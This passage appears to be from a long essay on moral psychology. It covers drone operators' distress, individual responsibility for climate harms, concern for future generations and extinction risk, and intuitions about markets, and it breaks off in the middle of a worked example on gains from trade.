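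Distance in miles therefore seems to matter less than whether the victim is present to the person doing the harm. The null result with shocks to people doesn't fully fit this pattern, possibly because someone suffered no matter what those participants chose, while Milgram's participants could spare the victim by stopping.

### What drone crews see

A military drone crew can be thousands of miles from a target and still watch it closely. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes how crews have to keep watching after a strike, as people on the ground carry away bleeding survivors or wrap the dead in blankets. The pilot of a conventional bomber may be much nearer to the target but see none of the aftermath.

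Most research on these crews measures post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting reaction to trauma that includes intrusive memories and constant alertness. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, about half of those invited. Of these, 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 10% to 18% in studies of troops returning from deployment. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, compared 2,856 drone operators with other enlisted soldiers. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk was 34% lower.

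*The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* presents the low rate of PTSD among Air Force drone operators as consistent with Milgram's results. But PTSD is a poor measure of whether killing feels wrong. Troops on the ground can develop it from danger to their own lives, even if they never harm anyone. Many drone operators only carry out surveillance, and one who calmly believes a strike was wrong may have no symptoms.

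Comparisons among drone operators are more informative, because all of them are physically safe. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) studied 715 operators who had witnessed at least one traumatic event on screen, and 6.15% of them met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Operators were more likely to meet the criteria if they had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or if they felt partly responsible for bystanders' injuries or deaths. Xue, Sun and colleagues write in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026) that crews who carry out strikes report more guilt and shame than those who only watch, although their rates of PTSD may not differ.

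Neither distance nor the lack of personal force prevents this distress. The video gives operators some of the cues that distance would otherwise remove, and they also know what they have done. The surveys can't separate these two influences. Researchers would need to compare crews who carry out similar strikes but see different amounts of the aftermath.

### Other explanations for the aversion

People may learn to dislike certain acts. Children discover early that pushing and hitting make others cry and get the child into trouble, while flipping a switch rarely hurts anyone. All cultures regulate violence, so this learning could produce the same pattern in 45 countries without an inherited aversion to personal force. It would also explain why firing a fake gun is stressful, since guns are too recent for selection to have shaped a specific response to them. If this account is right, the aversion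 still generalizes poorly to unfamiliar devices, but because of what people learned as children rather than the setting in which humans evolved.

Ratings of an act may also reflect judgments of the person who would do it. Someone who throws a man off a bridge may seem more callous than someone who kills him by pulling a lever. Bostyn's sample offers a little support for this idea, since students who approved more of sacrificing one person for several scored somewhat higher on a measure of psychopathic traits (r = 0.24). But if character judgments were the whole explanation, the method of killing should matter much less when people choose for themselves, and it did matter in Alfeo's first experiment.

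A third possibility is that people doubt the plan would work. They may think the man might resist the push or fail to stop the trolley, even if the story says otherwise. Greene and colleagues asked participants how likely the plan was to work in real life, and those who expected a worse result found the act less acceptable. When Greene and colleagues adjusted for these expectations, personal force still had an effect, so doubt probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The adjustment is imperfect because participants gave their estimates after judging the act and may have chosen estimates that justified their judgment.

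There is good evidence that personal force affects moral judgment, but much weaker evidence that evolution produced the effect. Greene has used results like these to argue that some intuitions deserve less trust, and his argument depends partly on where the aversion comes from. Researchers could test this by comparing reactions to a push, a thrown spear and a gunshot among people who grew up around different weapons. If the aversion is an inherited response to ancestral violence, people should find the spear about as aversive as the push, even if they have never seen anyone use one. Their reactions should depend on which weapons they know if the aversion is learned.

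## Do harms caused jointly by many people escape moral judgment?

In a trolley story, it is clear who acted and who died. Climate change, by contrast, is a many-hands harm, one that many people produce together and to which each contributes little. If moral judgment evolved to deal with thieves and killers, it may hardly respond to such harms. But some philosophers think one person's contribution is too small to be wrong. If they are right, feeling little about it isn't a mistake.

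### What ordinary blame looks for

The philosopher Dale Jamieson argued in 1992 that people's standard picture of responsibility fits climate change badly. Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, describes this picture as one individual's action causing a specific harm to another individual nearby.

Jamieson later illustrated the problem with a stolen bicycle. In the first version, Jack intentionally takes Jill's bicycle, and anyone can trace her loss to him. In the second, Jack is one of many strangers who each take one part of it. In the third, Jill lives on another continent and loses her bicycle through a long chain of events that began when Jack ordered a used one from a shop. In the last, Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up the materials needed to make bicycles. Each change makes it harder to see Jack as having wronged Jill, and climate change combines all three.

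The psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff made a similar case in a 2012 review. Intention may be the most important missing cue, since nobody drives to warm the planet and people judge unintended harm more leniently. The victims are also mostly far away or not yet born. Other obstacles in the review have little to do with missing cues: people who feel accused tend to defend themselves, and political loyalties affect which problems people see as moral ones. The review drew mostly on research about other topics, so it doesn't show how much each obstacle matters for climate change.

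### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Persson and Savulescu say that people evolved to feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and to feel responsible in proportion to how much they contribute. This worked well enough when a person could injure only a few others and do little for strangers. But when a billion drivers do great damage together, each feels almost no responsibility and so has little motive to stop. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people need better moral motivation, and that biomedical treatments might eventually help provide it.

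Harms caused jointly by many people may be older than this argument suggests. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. Taking one extra fish makes no difference, but if several dozen people each take one, the fish population crashes. Ancestral foragers could have faced the same problem with game or shellfish. However, villagers can see what their neighbors catch and complain about it, which drivers on different continents can't do. The number and anonymity of the contributors may therefore be new, even if the small size of each contribution is not.

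Persson and Savulescu also assume that it is a defect for people to feel less responsible when they contribute less. Whether this assumption is right depends on whether a small contribution does any harm.

### The case that one drive does no harm

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, considers someone who drives a gas-guzzling SUV just for fun. He accepts that people are warming the planet and that the results will be terrible. But he argues that the drive is not necessary for global warming, because it will happen anyway, and not sufficient, because one car's exhaust would do nothing if others emitted little. He adds that nobody can trace a flood or a drought to the drive. He then considers other moral principles that might forbid it and concludes that none does. Freiman (2024) notes that this is a survey of failed arguments and not a general account of why there is no obligation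 to refrain, so a better principle could still overturn the conclusion.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend the same view and add that climate harms emerge only from very large quantities of gas. *Emergence and Incremental Impact*, a 2020 blog post, replies that if a quantity of gas does harm, and some smaller quantity would not have done that harm, then some addition between the two must have made the difference.

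A defender can answer that there need not be an exact point. *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* (Vance 2025) quotes Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison with baldness. A man who loses all his hair goes bald, but no single hair makes the difference. The comparison works best for harms with blurred boundaries, such as a sky that gradually turns hazy. It works less well for a flood, because there is a definite level at which water gets over the levee.

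### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people make several mistakes when they reason about what they do together. One is to credit each person with an equal share of the total. Suppose you are one of five people available, and any four of you can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, the other four save the miners, and 110 people survive instead of 100. Counting equal shares would wrongly favor the platform, because it would credit you with 25 lives there and only ten elsewhere. Kagan also rejects equal shares because they don't measure what your own act changes.

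Another mistake is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit thought each still acted wrongly, because together they killed him. This challenges Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that an unnecessary contribution does no harm. But unlike either shooter, a driver intends no harm and could never cause a drought with the exhaust from one car.

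Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances and imperceptible effects. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of the same thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer could say that no victim feels any worse because of him, but by the end all the victims are in agony.

### The expected-harm reply

Kagan thinks the problem can be solved by taking tiny chances seriously. Suppose that every Nth drive triggers a harm of size N, and that no driver knows where the count stands. The expected harm of a drive, which is the chance of triggering the harm multiplied by its size, is

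(1/N) × N = 1.

If every millionth drive triggers a flood that does $1 million of damage, one drive has an expected cost of $1. If it takes ten million drives to trigger a flood but the flood does $10 million of damage, the expected cost is still $1. A low chance of triggering a flood therefore doesn't excuse the driver. The drive may still be justified, since an afternoon's pleasure may be worth more than a dollar. But the real expected harm could be much higher. The philosopher Avram Hiller started from an estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions seriously harm one or two people, and calculated that a Sunday drive is as bad as ruining someone's afternoon.

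Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, denies that the chance is always one in N. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next. By the expected-harm argument, a buyer has a one in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, which is one shirt on average. But anyone who knows his sales record can see that any given purchase almost certainly won't be number 18,001. Budolfson thinks waste and surplus stock have a similar effect in the meat industry, so that buying one chicken barely changes the expected number of chickens farmers raise. Alastair Norcross, who like Kagan has defended the expected-harm argument, replies that such complications in the supply chain do not invalidate the calculations.

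The climate case differs from the T-shirt case because emissions do keep crossing thresholds. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* discusses another of Budolfson's objections, that if one driver stays at home, everyone else's emissions will cross the threshold a moment later anyway. People emit about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or more than 1,100 tonnes a second, so skipping a drive that emits 20 kilograms delays a threshold by less than 20 millionths of a second.

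The philosopher John Broome answers that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even this difference in timing could change where a storm goes. Nefsky objects that the change is just as likely to spare a town as to destroy one, so the chances cancel out. She finds another reply more convincing. Emissions may eventually peak and decline, and if the last threshold lies exactly at the peak, the world would not have crossed it without every earlier drive. Nefsky accepts that each drive therefore has some chance of doing harm, but thinks it is extremely small.

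The argument may need only an extremely small chance, such as one in a million. If nobody can predict where between two thresholds the gases will stop accumulating, one drive again has about a one in N chance of taking them past the next threshold. This assumes that staying at home doesn't lead others to emit more, for example by making fuel slightly cheaper.

### A dilemma for the expected-harm reply

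Nefsky's main objection doesn't depend on the exact chance of harm. She compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies off for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and pleasure. Lavish does nothing wrong by driving for fun if the expected harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, but if it is large enough, Green's rare trip is wrong too. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

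A defender of expected harm could accept that Green's trip is slightly wrong and add that Lavish does far more wrong overall. Nefsky instead wants an account on which people must do enough over time but have some choice about when, much as a duty to help others need not require helping on every occasion. She has also proposed that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this proposal fails by Nefsky's own standards.

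Even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about the drive, people may still have duties concerning climate change. Godoy distinguishes a direct duty to cut one's own emissions from an indirect duty to press governments and other institutions to act. But Nefsky points out that political action raises the same problem, since one signature on a petition also seems to make no difference. People who feel little guilt about a single drive may be judging it correctly, but they would be wrong to infer that the total harm is nobody's concern.

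### What people do when others share a decision

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when their own choice may not matter. In the first experiment, 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, could take €10 and let a healthy mouse die, or take nothing and save it. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight without knowing what the rest of their group chose, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. Of those in groups, 58.6% took it, and every group lost all its mice. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterward.

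The difference was barely statistically significant, but it appeared again when 241 other people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity for children with cancer. This time 39.7% took the €10 when they decided alone, and 58.3% did so in groups of eight, where a single selfish choice canceled the whole group's donation. When people made the choice a second time, the share who took the €10 rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among those who decided alone.

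Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a person's choice decides the outcome, and M the amount of money that saving the mice is worth to that person. Someone who cares only about results takes the €10 if

p × M ≤ €10.

A person who values the mice at €50 would therefore save them when deciding alone. In a group, the same person would take the money if the chance that all seven others refuse it was 20% or less. Consistent with this rule, participants who thought their choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money. They might have adopted such beliefs as an excuse, but uninvolved observers of the charity experiment estimated similar chances. Contrary to the rule, 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice wouldn't save the mice still refused the money.

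People can therefore behave worse in groups even if they care just as much about the victims. But in these groups, one selfish choice did all the damage and further ones added nothing, whereas drivers each add a little to a shared harm. The results show how people act when they think the harm will happen anyway, but not how they judge small additions to a growing harm.

Earlier research found that people also help less when others could help instead. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the recorded seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. One person's help would have been enough, so the students could not say that helping was pointless. Those who did not go may have expected someone else to.

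Sharing a decision can also affect how others assign blame. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher ran an experiment in which participants could divide money themselves or delegate the decision to another player. When the delegate chose an unfair division, the people who lost out mostly punished the delegate, even though the first player could have prevented it. Unlike the experiments in Bonn, this one measured moral judgment directly, but only two people could be blamed, rather than millions.

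### People do moralize some joint harms

People condemn littering even though one wrapper hardly changes a park. Smoking was once widely seen as a matter of taste, but many people now disapprove of it morally, especially when others have to breathe the smoke. Emissions have begun to draw similar disapproval. In a 2019 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the writer admits being embarrassed to be seen in an SUV and describes Europeans who have switched from planes to trains because of *flygskam*, Swedish for flight shame. These anecdotes don't show how common the feeling is.

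In all these examples, other people can easily see who is responsible, whether it's a smoker, a litterer or a colleague who flies to a beach holiday. People may therefore be able to condemn a small contribution once a social norm links the harm to a visible act, even if they can't trace that act's effects. This counts against the claim that harms caused jointly by many people can't provoke moral feeling, though it doesn't apply well to emissions that nobody sees, such as those from making cement.

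A survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries by Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) also contradicts the idea that people don't care. It found that 69% were willing to contribute 1% of their income to fight global warming, 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 89% wanted their government to do more. But people greatly underestimated one another, guessing on average that 43% of their compatriots would contribute the 1%. Nobody had to pay, so the share who would actually contribute is probably lower than 69%. Still, people who would do their part if others did may hold back because they wrongly expect others to refuse.

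### Weak feelings or bad incentives?

Incentives can prevent action even when everyone would benefit from it. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer 2% of the damage avoids only $4 of it by cutting a tonne, so a government that considers only its own citizens won't do it. If fifty such countries each cut a tonne, each pays $50 and avoids $200 of damage. They can all know this and still fail to act, because each does better if the others cut emissions and it doesn't.

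Concern for strangers can change the result. The person who pays the $50 prevents $200 of damage, almost all of it to other people, so anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than a quarter of their own should be willing to pay. Incentives therefore stop only people who care less about strangers than that, or who doubt that their contribution will achieve anything. To this extent, Persson and Savulescu are right that stronger concern would help. But an enforceable agreement would make the cut worthwhile for every country even if people cared no more about strangers than they do now.

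If weak moral feeling were the main obstacle, people should also oppose rules that require everyone to contribute. That 89% want more from their governments suggests that most people don't oppose such rules in general. Real policies are a harder test because people have to pay for them. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned increase in fuel taxes after weeks of protests, although the increase would have applied to all drivers. Many of the protesters lived in places where they had to drive. They may have cared too little about climate change, but they complained that the tax put an unfair share of the cost on them.

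## Do people care about future generations and human extinction?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so a war that killed everyone might prevent nearly all of human history.

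Utilitarians would agree with Parfit because extinction would prevent a vast amount of happiness. He pointed out that people who care more about science, art and justice could agree too, if they think the greatest achievements are still to come.

### How the public compares the outcomes

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to make a version of this comparison. Their smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people, which made recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Those participants were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. Only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans chose the second, which Schubert and colleagues described as finding extinction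 "uniquely bad". Among Oxford students, 37% (24 of 65) did.

Other participants read altered versions:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, it has a very long and far happier future | 77% | 67% |

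Every version except sterilization in the United States raised the share significantly. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long-term future unless something reminds them of it. Counting the dead does give the majority answer, since in a population of 8 billion the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion. This differs from scope insensitivity because people who reason this way respond to numbers but count only people already alive. The zebra result is harder to interpret, since people may value wild animals mainly as species and humans mainly as individuals.

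People may also have different beliefs about recovery. Let D be the loss if everyone now alive dies, F the loss of humanity's future, and r the chance that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe recover. The first step then costs 0.8D + (1 − r)F and the second costs 0.2D + rF, so the second is worse only if

(2r − 1) × F > 0.6 × D.

Someone who thinks the survivors have at most a 50% chance of recovering should therefore choose the first difference, however much they value the future. Participants were told nothing about recovery in the original version, that it was possible in the version with the reminder, and that it would happen in the version with the happy future. Some may have changed their answers because they became more confident of recovery, not because they cared more about the future.

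### How far ahead concern reaches

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) asked 499 Americans how much moral concern they had for each of the next 50 generations, counting 25 years as a generation. On average, concern fell to zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years. The standard deviation was 21 generations. Answers spread evenly across the scale would have given about 14, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. The scale stopped at 50, so the true average may be higher.

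Participants thought society should consider about 17 generations in its collective decisions, and that the government should consider about 16. A second sample guessed how other Americans would answer, and their guesses were lower than the first sample's answers on all three questions. For moral concern, they guessed 21 generations instead of 28. Law and colleagues call this a drastic underestimate, but the differences were fairly small compared with the spread of the guesses (d = 0.24 to 0.35).

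Some people report strong concern for future generations that doesn't fade with distance in time. In *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Between 20% and 25% averaged above 75 out of 100 when the statements concerned people 1,000 years ahead, and stayed at that level for people a million years ahead. Agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice, so these answers don't show what people would give up for future generations.

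The same research found support in both parties for policies and institutions that protect future generations. Such proposals include legislative seats for younger representatives and mandatory cuts in non-renewable energy. People greatly underestimated how many others supported these measures, and correcting that misperception increased their own support.

Increasing people's concern for future generations may reduce their concern for others. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found that appeals on behalf of future generations could increase moral concern for them. When people had to treat concern as a fixed amount, they gave more to future generations by giving less to members of their own groups.

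### Time and the missing victim

Selection could have favored a preference for the near future. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* explains that distant outcomes are harder to predict, and that an animal that keeps waiting for them may lose more than it gains. That reasoning concerns an animal's own rewards, but people might similarly care less about other people's welfare when it is further in the future.

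Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, asked 399 people to imagine a jogger named Mary who breaks her ankle either today or 25 years from now. Participants felt less distress about the future injury (d = 0.23), although they did not expect it to hurt significantly less. In a larger experiment, 2,448 people could give part of a possible $20 bonus to a charity that reduces air pollution. They gave an average of $10.50 when told it would help people today and $9.89, only about 6% less, when told it would help people 200 years from now.

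Time made more difference when participants had to choose between helping present and future people. Participants choosing whether to treat 3 people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years leaned toward the 3 (3.2 on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral). They may have assumed that medicine would improve by then. The charity's description, by contrast, told donors that even small gifts would make a very big difference.

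The lack of an identifiable victim can't explain why people felt less for the future Mary, because she had the same name and injury in both versions. In another experiment, people spent 30 seconds imagining the facial expression and sounds of Mary 200 years from now. They then felt about as much empathy as people who had read about her in the present. But nobody imagined the present Mary in the same detail, so the exercise might increase empathy for anyone. The large replications on charitable giving also found that people didn't help identified victims more. The lack of identifiable victims therefore looks like a weak explanation for why people neglect the future, although vivid images may still help people feel more.

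### Doubt about having any effect

People who care about the future may still doubt that they can improve it. In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of this doubt from the effect of distance in time. They asked 246 Americans to choose between certainly saving one person now and possibly saving ten people in 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. The chance of saving the ten varied from 0% to 100%.

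Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible, now or in the future, should choose the future group once the chance of saving it exceeds 10%, since a 10% chance of saving ten lives saves one life on average. Someone who switches to the future group only when the chance reaches p values each future life at 1/(10p) of a present one. For example, someone who switches at 75% values a future life at about 0.13 of a present life.

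Participants were more likely to choose the future group as the chance of success rose, so doubt about success does matter. They also demanded a higher chance when the group lived further in the future, which suggests that distance in time matters too. But participants may have assumed lower odds than the ones stated, because hardly anything a person does today has a known 90% chance of saving ten lives in 100,000 years. Some of their apparent preference for the present may therefore be reasonable doubt about whether they could help.

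In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 92% of 185 Americans said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk of human extinction at least slightly. Another group rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 out of 7, but typical citizens' ability at only 3.0. People therefore seem to doubt their own influence more than society's, as they may with climate change.

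### Disbelief in the risk

Most people don't dismiss the risk either. The median American in the same research put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5%, and the median among 143 Chinese participants was 15%. The median in a survey of 80 specialists was 6%. Between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction would be bad, while 7% to 9% said it would be good and the rest said it would be neither.

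Estimates of the risk from AI alone vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, attendees' median answer was a 40% to 60% chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The attendees had chosen to come, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

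People still rank other problems above extinction risk. When asked about extinction risk alone, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing it should be society's highest priority. But when 251 others ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction would have to be 30% before preventing it should be the top priority.

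Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. Before asking about extinction, they asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people didn't give extinction higher priority relative to other issues. Training in expected-value reasoning also left priorities unchanged, but it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%, which suggests that people don't hold these estimates firmly.

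People's priorities may depend on context, even though these two lessons didn't change them. On the same scale from −3 to +3, the untrained group in one of Coleman and colleagues' experiments slightly favored preventing extinction over current problems (+0.54), while the untrained group in another slightly favored current problems (−0.68). The two groups had answered different questions beforehand. These results give some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that priorities may be relatively fixed.

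### Do merely possible people have a claim?

Some people may give the far future little weight because of a considered moral view. They may think that we should help people who exist or will exist anyway, but that nobody loses anything by never being born. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it does not harm the generations that would have followed. Someone with this view could give the majority answer to Parfit's comparison without any failure of feeling.

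This view still allows strong concern for future people. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked it, so anyone who thinks people have claims once their existence is settled can condemn him.

Parfit's objection to the view concerns choices that affect who is born. A national energy policy changes when people meet and have children, so after a few centuries it may lead to an entirely different population. If a cheap policy eventually causes a disaster, its victims might never have existed under a safer one. As long as their lives were worth living, the cheap policy was not worse for them, so a principle that forbids only what is worse for someone does not forbid it. Parfit thought this conclusion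 was clearly mistaken, but he admitted that he had not found a theory that explained why the policy was wrong without having absurd implications in other cases. In a later talk, he said he had once hoped everyone would agree that such harms are just as bad as harms to people who would have existed either way, but not everyone did.

*The Two-Tier Problem* gives another reason why people might, on reflection, care less about future generations. Parents and doctors have special duties, usually to people who already exist. A philanthropist with no such relationship to anyone may have equally strong reasons to help present and future people.

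It isn't clear how many members of the public hold the view about merely possible people. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.5 out of 7, close to neutral. For someone who strictly holds the view, extinction shouldn't be worse if the people it prevents would have been very happy. Yet most participants found extinction uniquely bad when they read about a happy future, which suggests that only a minority hold the view strictly. But the text they read also mentioned the loss of all human knowledge and culture, which people can regret without thinking that possible people have claims.

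The view also can't fully explain why extinction ranks below homelessness. In a population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. People could still reasonably rank extinction lower if they think money would do little to reduce the risk.

### Children, grandchildren and legacy

Evolved concern for family gives people some stake in the future, but that concern is unlikely to extend very far. A child inherits half of a parent's genes, and the expected share halves with each further generation, falling below 0.1% after ten. If everyone has two children, the number of descendants doubles each generation, so their combined share stays the same. However, ancestral people could feed a grandchild but had almost no way to help a particular descendant 28 generations later. Selection therefore had little opportunity to shape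 a specific concern for such distant descendants, whom nobody can see or hear.

In five studies with 1,652 participants, *Moral Future-Thinking* found that participants cared less about people further in the future, and that this drop was larger for socially close people than for socially distant ones. This fits the idea that people's special concern for those close to them fades when they imagine people in the far future. Another possible explanation is that concern for socially distant people starts lower and has less room to fall.

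The wish to leave a legacy, or to be well remembered after death, can also motivate concern for the future. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) report that this wish predicts moral concern for future generations, as does gratitude to past generations. In experiments reviewed in *Responsibility to future generations*, making people think about their legacy increased several kinds of pro-environmental attitudes or behavior, so the link is at least partly causal.

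Reputation may explain part of this effect, since a donor's contemporaries can admire a gift to future people even though the recipients can't repay it. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* notes that future people also can't take part in today's decisions or hold anyone to account for them. People who want to be remembered have a reason to care whether humanity survives, but less reason to care about the welfare of people who will never have heard of them. Neither family feeling nor a wish to be remembered easily explains strong concern for people a million years from now, so those who report it may be applying a general principle about whose welfare counts.

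## Do moral intuitions misjudge markets?

In a market, strangers can benefit each other without caring about each other. A baker who doesn't care about his customers' welfare still sells them bread. Climate change and the far future may call for more concern than people have, but some theorists think markets pose a different problem, in which people do damage by applying feelings that suited small groups to exchanges among millions.

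### Hayek and the small band

Hayek made this argument in lectures from the 1970s and in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He thought human instincts formed in roving bands whose members pursued common aims and knew one another's needs. In a modern economy, nobody can know the needs of everyone who uses tin. But when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing why. Hayek concluded that running the whole economy by the band's rules of solidarity and sharing would destroy the system that feeds most people now alive. He also thought applying market rules within families and friendships would destroy them, so people have to live by two sets of rules at once.

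Hayek offered no experiments, and he treated sharing as one general instinct, which fits foragers poorly.

### Luck, effort and the law

Cosmides and Tooby (2006), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, describe several specific instincts that they call moral heuristics, which are simple rules of judgment that use few cues. Foragers usually share meat across the band but share plant foods mainly within the family. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to luck. Among the Ache, hunters come back with nothing about four times in ten, and one hunter's failure barely predicts another's. If failures are independent, two hunters who pool their catch both fail only 16% of the time, and five all fail about 1% of the time. Gathering depends more on effort, so sharing plants widely would mostly move food from people who work harder to people who work less.

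On this account, selection produced a wish to help people who suffer bad luck and a reluctance to help people who don't try. Cosmides and Tooby cite experiments by Kameda and colleagues in which Japanese and American students were more willing to share money that came from luck, even when the effort was the same. They see the same rules in arguments about homelessness. The two sides disagree about whether homeless people are victims of misfortune or brought it on themselves, but hardly anyone argues that victims of misfortune deserve no help.

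These rules can cause trouble when voters write them into law. Rent control seems to make fortunate landlords share with unlucky tenants, but it can also discourage people from building or letting homes. Cosmides and Tooby cite a 1990 comparison of American cities in which those with rent control had more homelessness. This is weak evidence, because cities already short of housing may have been more likely to adopt rent control. Still, the aim of helping unlucky tenants is separate from the belief that rent control achieves it. Cosmides and Tooby recommend tax-funded housing vouchers, which would also help these tenants.

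### Folk-economic beliefs

In 2018, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen extended this approach to folk-economic beliefs, the views that people without training in economics hold about the economy. They start from the premise that the mind contains many specialized systems with built-in assumptions about their subjects, a view Boyer also sets out in *Human Cultures through the Scientific Lens* (2021). Ideas that fit these assumptions seem obvious.

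One such system deals with coalitions. If people think of countries as rival groups, another country's gain from trade looks like a loss for their own. Immigrants can look like newcomers who draw on a group's resources before contributing to them. Intuitions about ownership make a job seem like something a foreigner can steal. Intuitions about exchange evolved for dealings between partners who knew each other and could go elsewhere. A large company's profits can therefore look like exploitation of a weaker partner, and a legal price limit can look like a simple remedy.

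The journal published the article with 32 commentaries, many of them critical. Some commentators complained that the systems could explain almost anything. For example, combining ownership with free-rider detection and leaving out coalitions could just as easily explain fervent public opposition to tariffs, even though the public doesn't fervently oppose them. Others pointed out that the beliefs vary a great deal. In a 2014 survey, 40% of Britons thought immigration was good for the economy and 36% thought it was bad. *Sense or non sense* also treats individual and cultural differences as a central challenge for the account, but suggests that adding cultural learning could rescue it.

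*Why Do People Believe in a Zero-Sum Economy?* (Johnson, 2018) tested the claim about coalitions more directly. If trade looks harmful because of rivalry between countries, trade within a country should look harmless. But Americans also thought that Arizona "loses" when it imports shoes from Iowa, though less than when it imports them from Thailand. Rivalry may therefore strengthen a suspicion of trade that has another source.

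More sympathetic commentators showed that these judgments respond to information. They asked 198 people what a chief executive should earn. The median answer was $500,000 if the executive had raised yearly profits by $12 million, and $200,000 if the executive had raised them by $500,000. People favored higher pay for a larger contribution, but only two and a half times as much for a contribution 24 times as large.

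### Where the gain in a trade comes from

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one side's gain must be another's loss. A voluntary trade needn't have a loser. If Sally would pay up to $45 for a shirt and the shopkeeper, Tony, would accept anything above the $18 it costs him to supply it, both gain at any price in between.

| Price | Sally's gain | Tony's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $25 | $2 | $27 |
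| $30 | $15 | $12 | $27 |
| $40 | $5 | $22 | $27 |

If v is the shirt's value to the buyer, c its cost to the seller and p the price, then

(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c.

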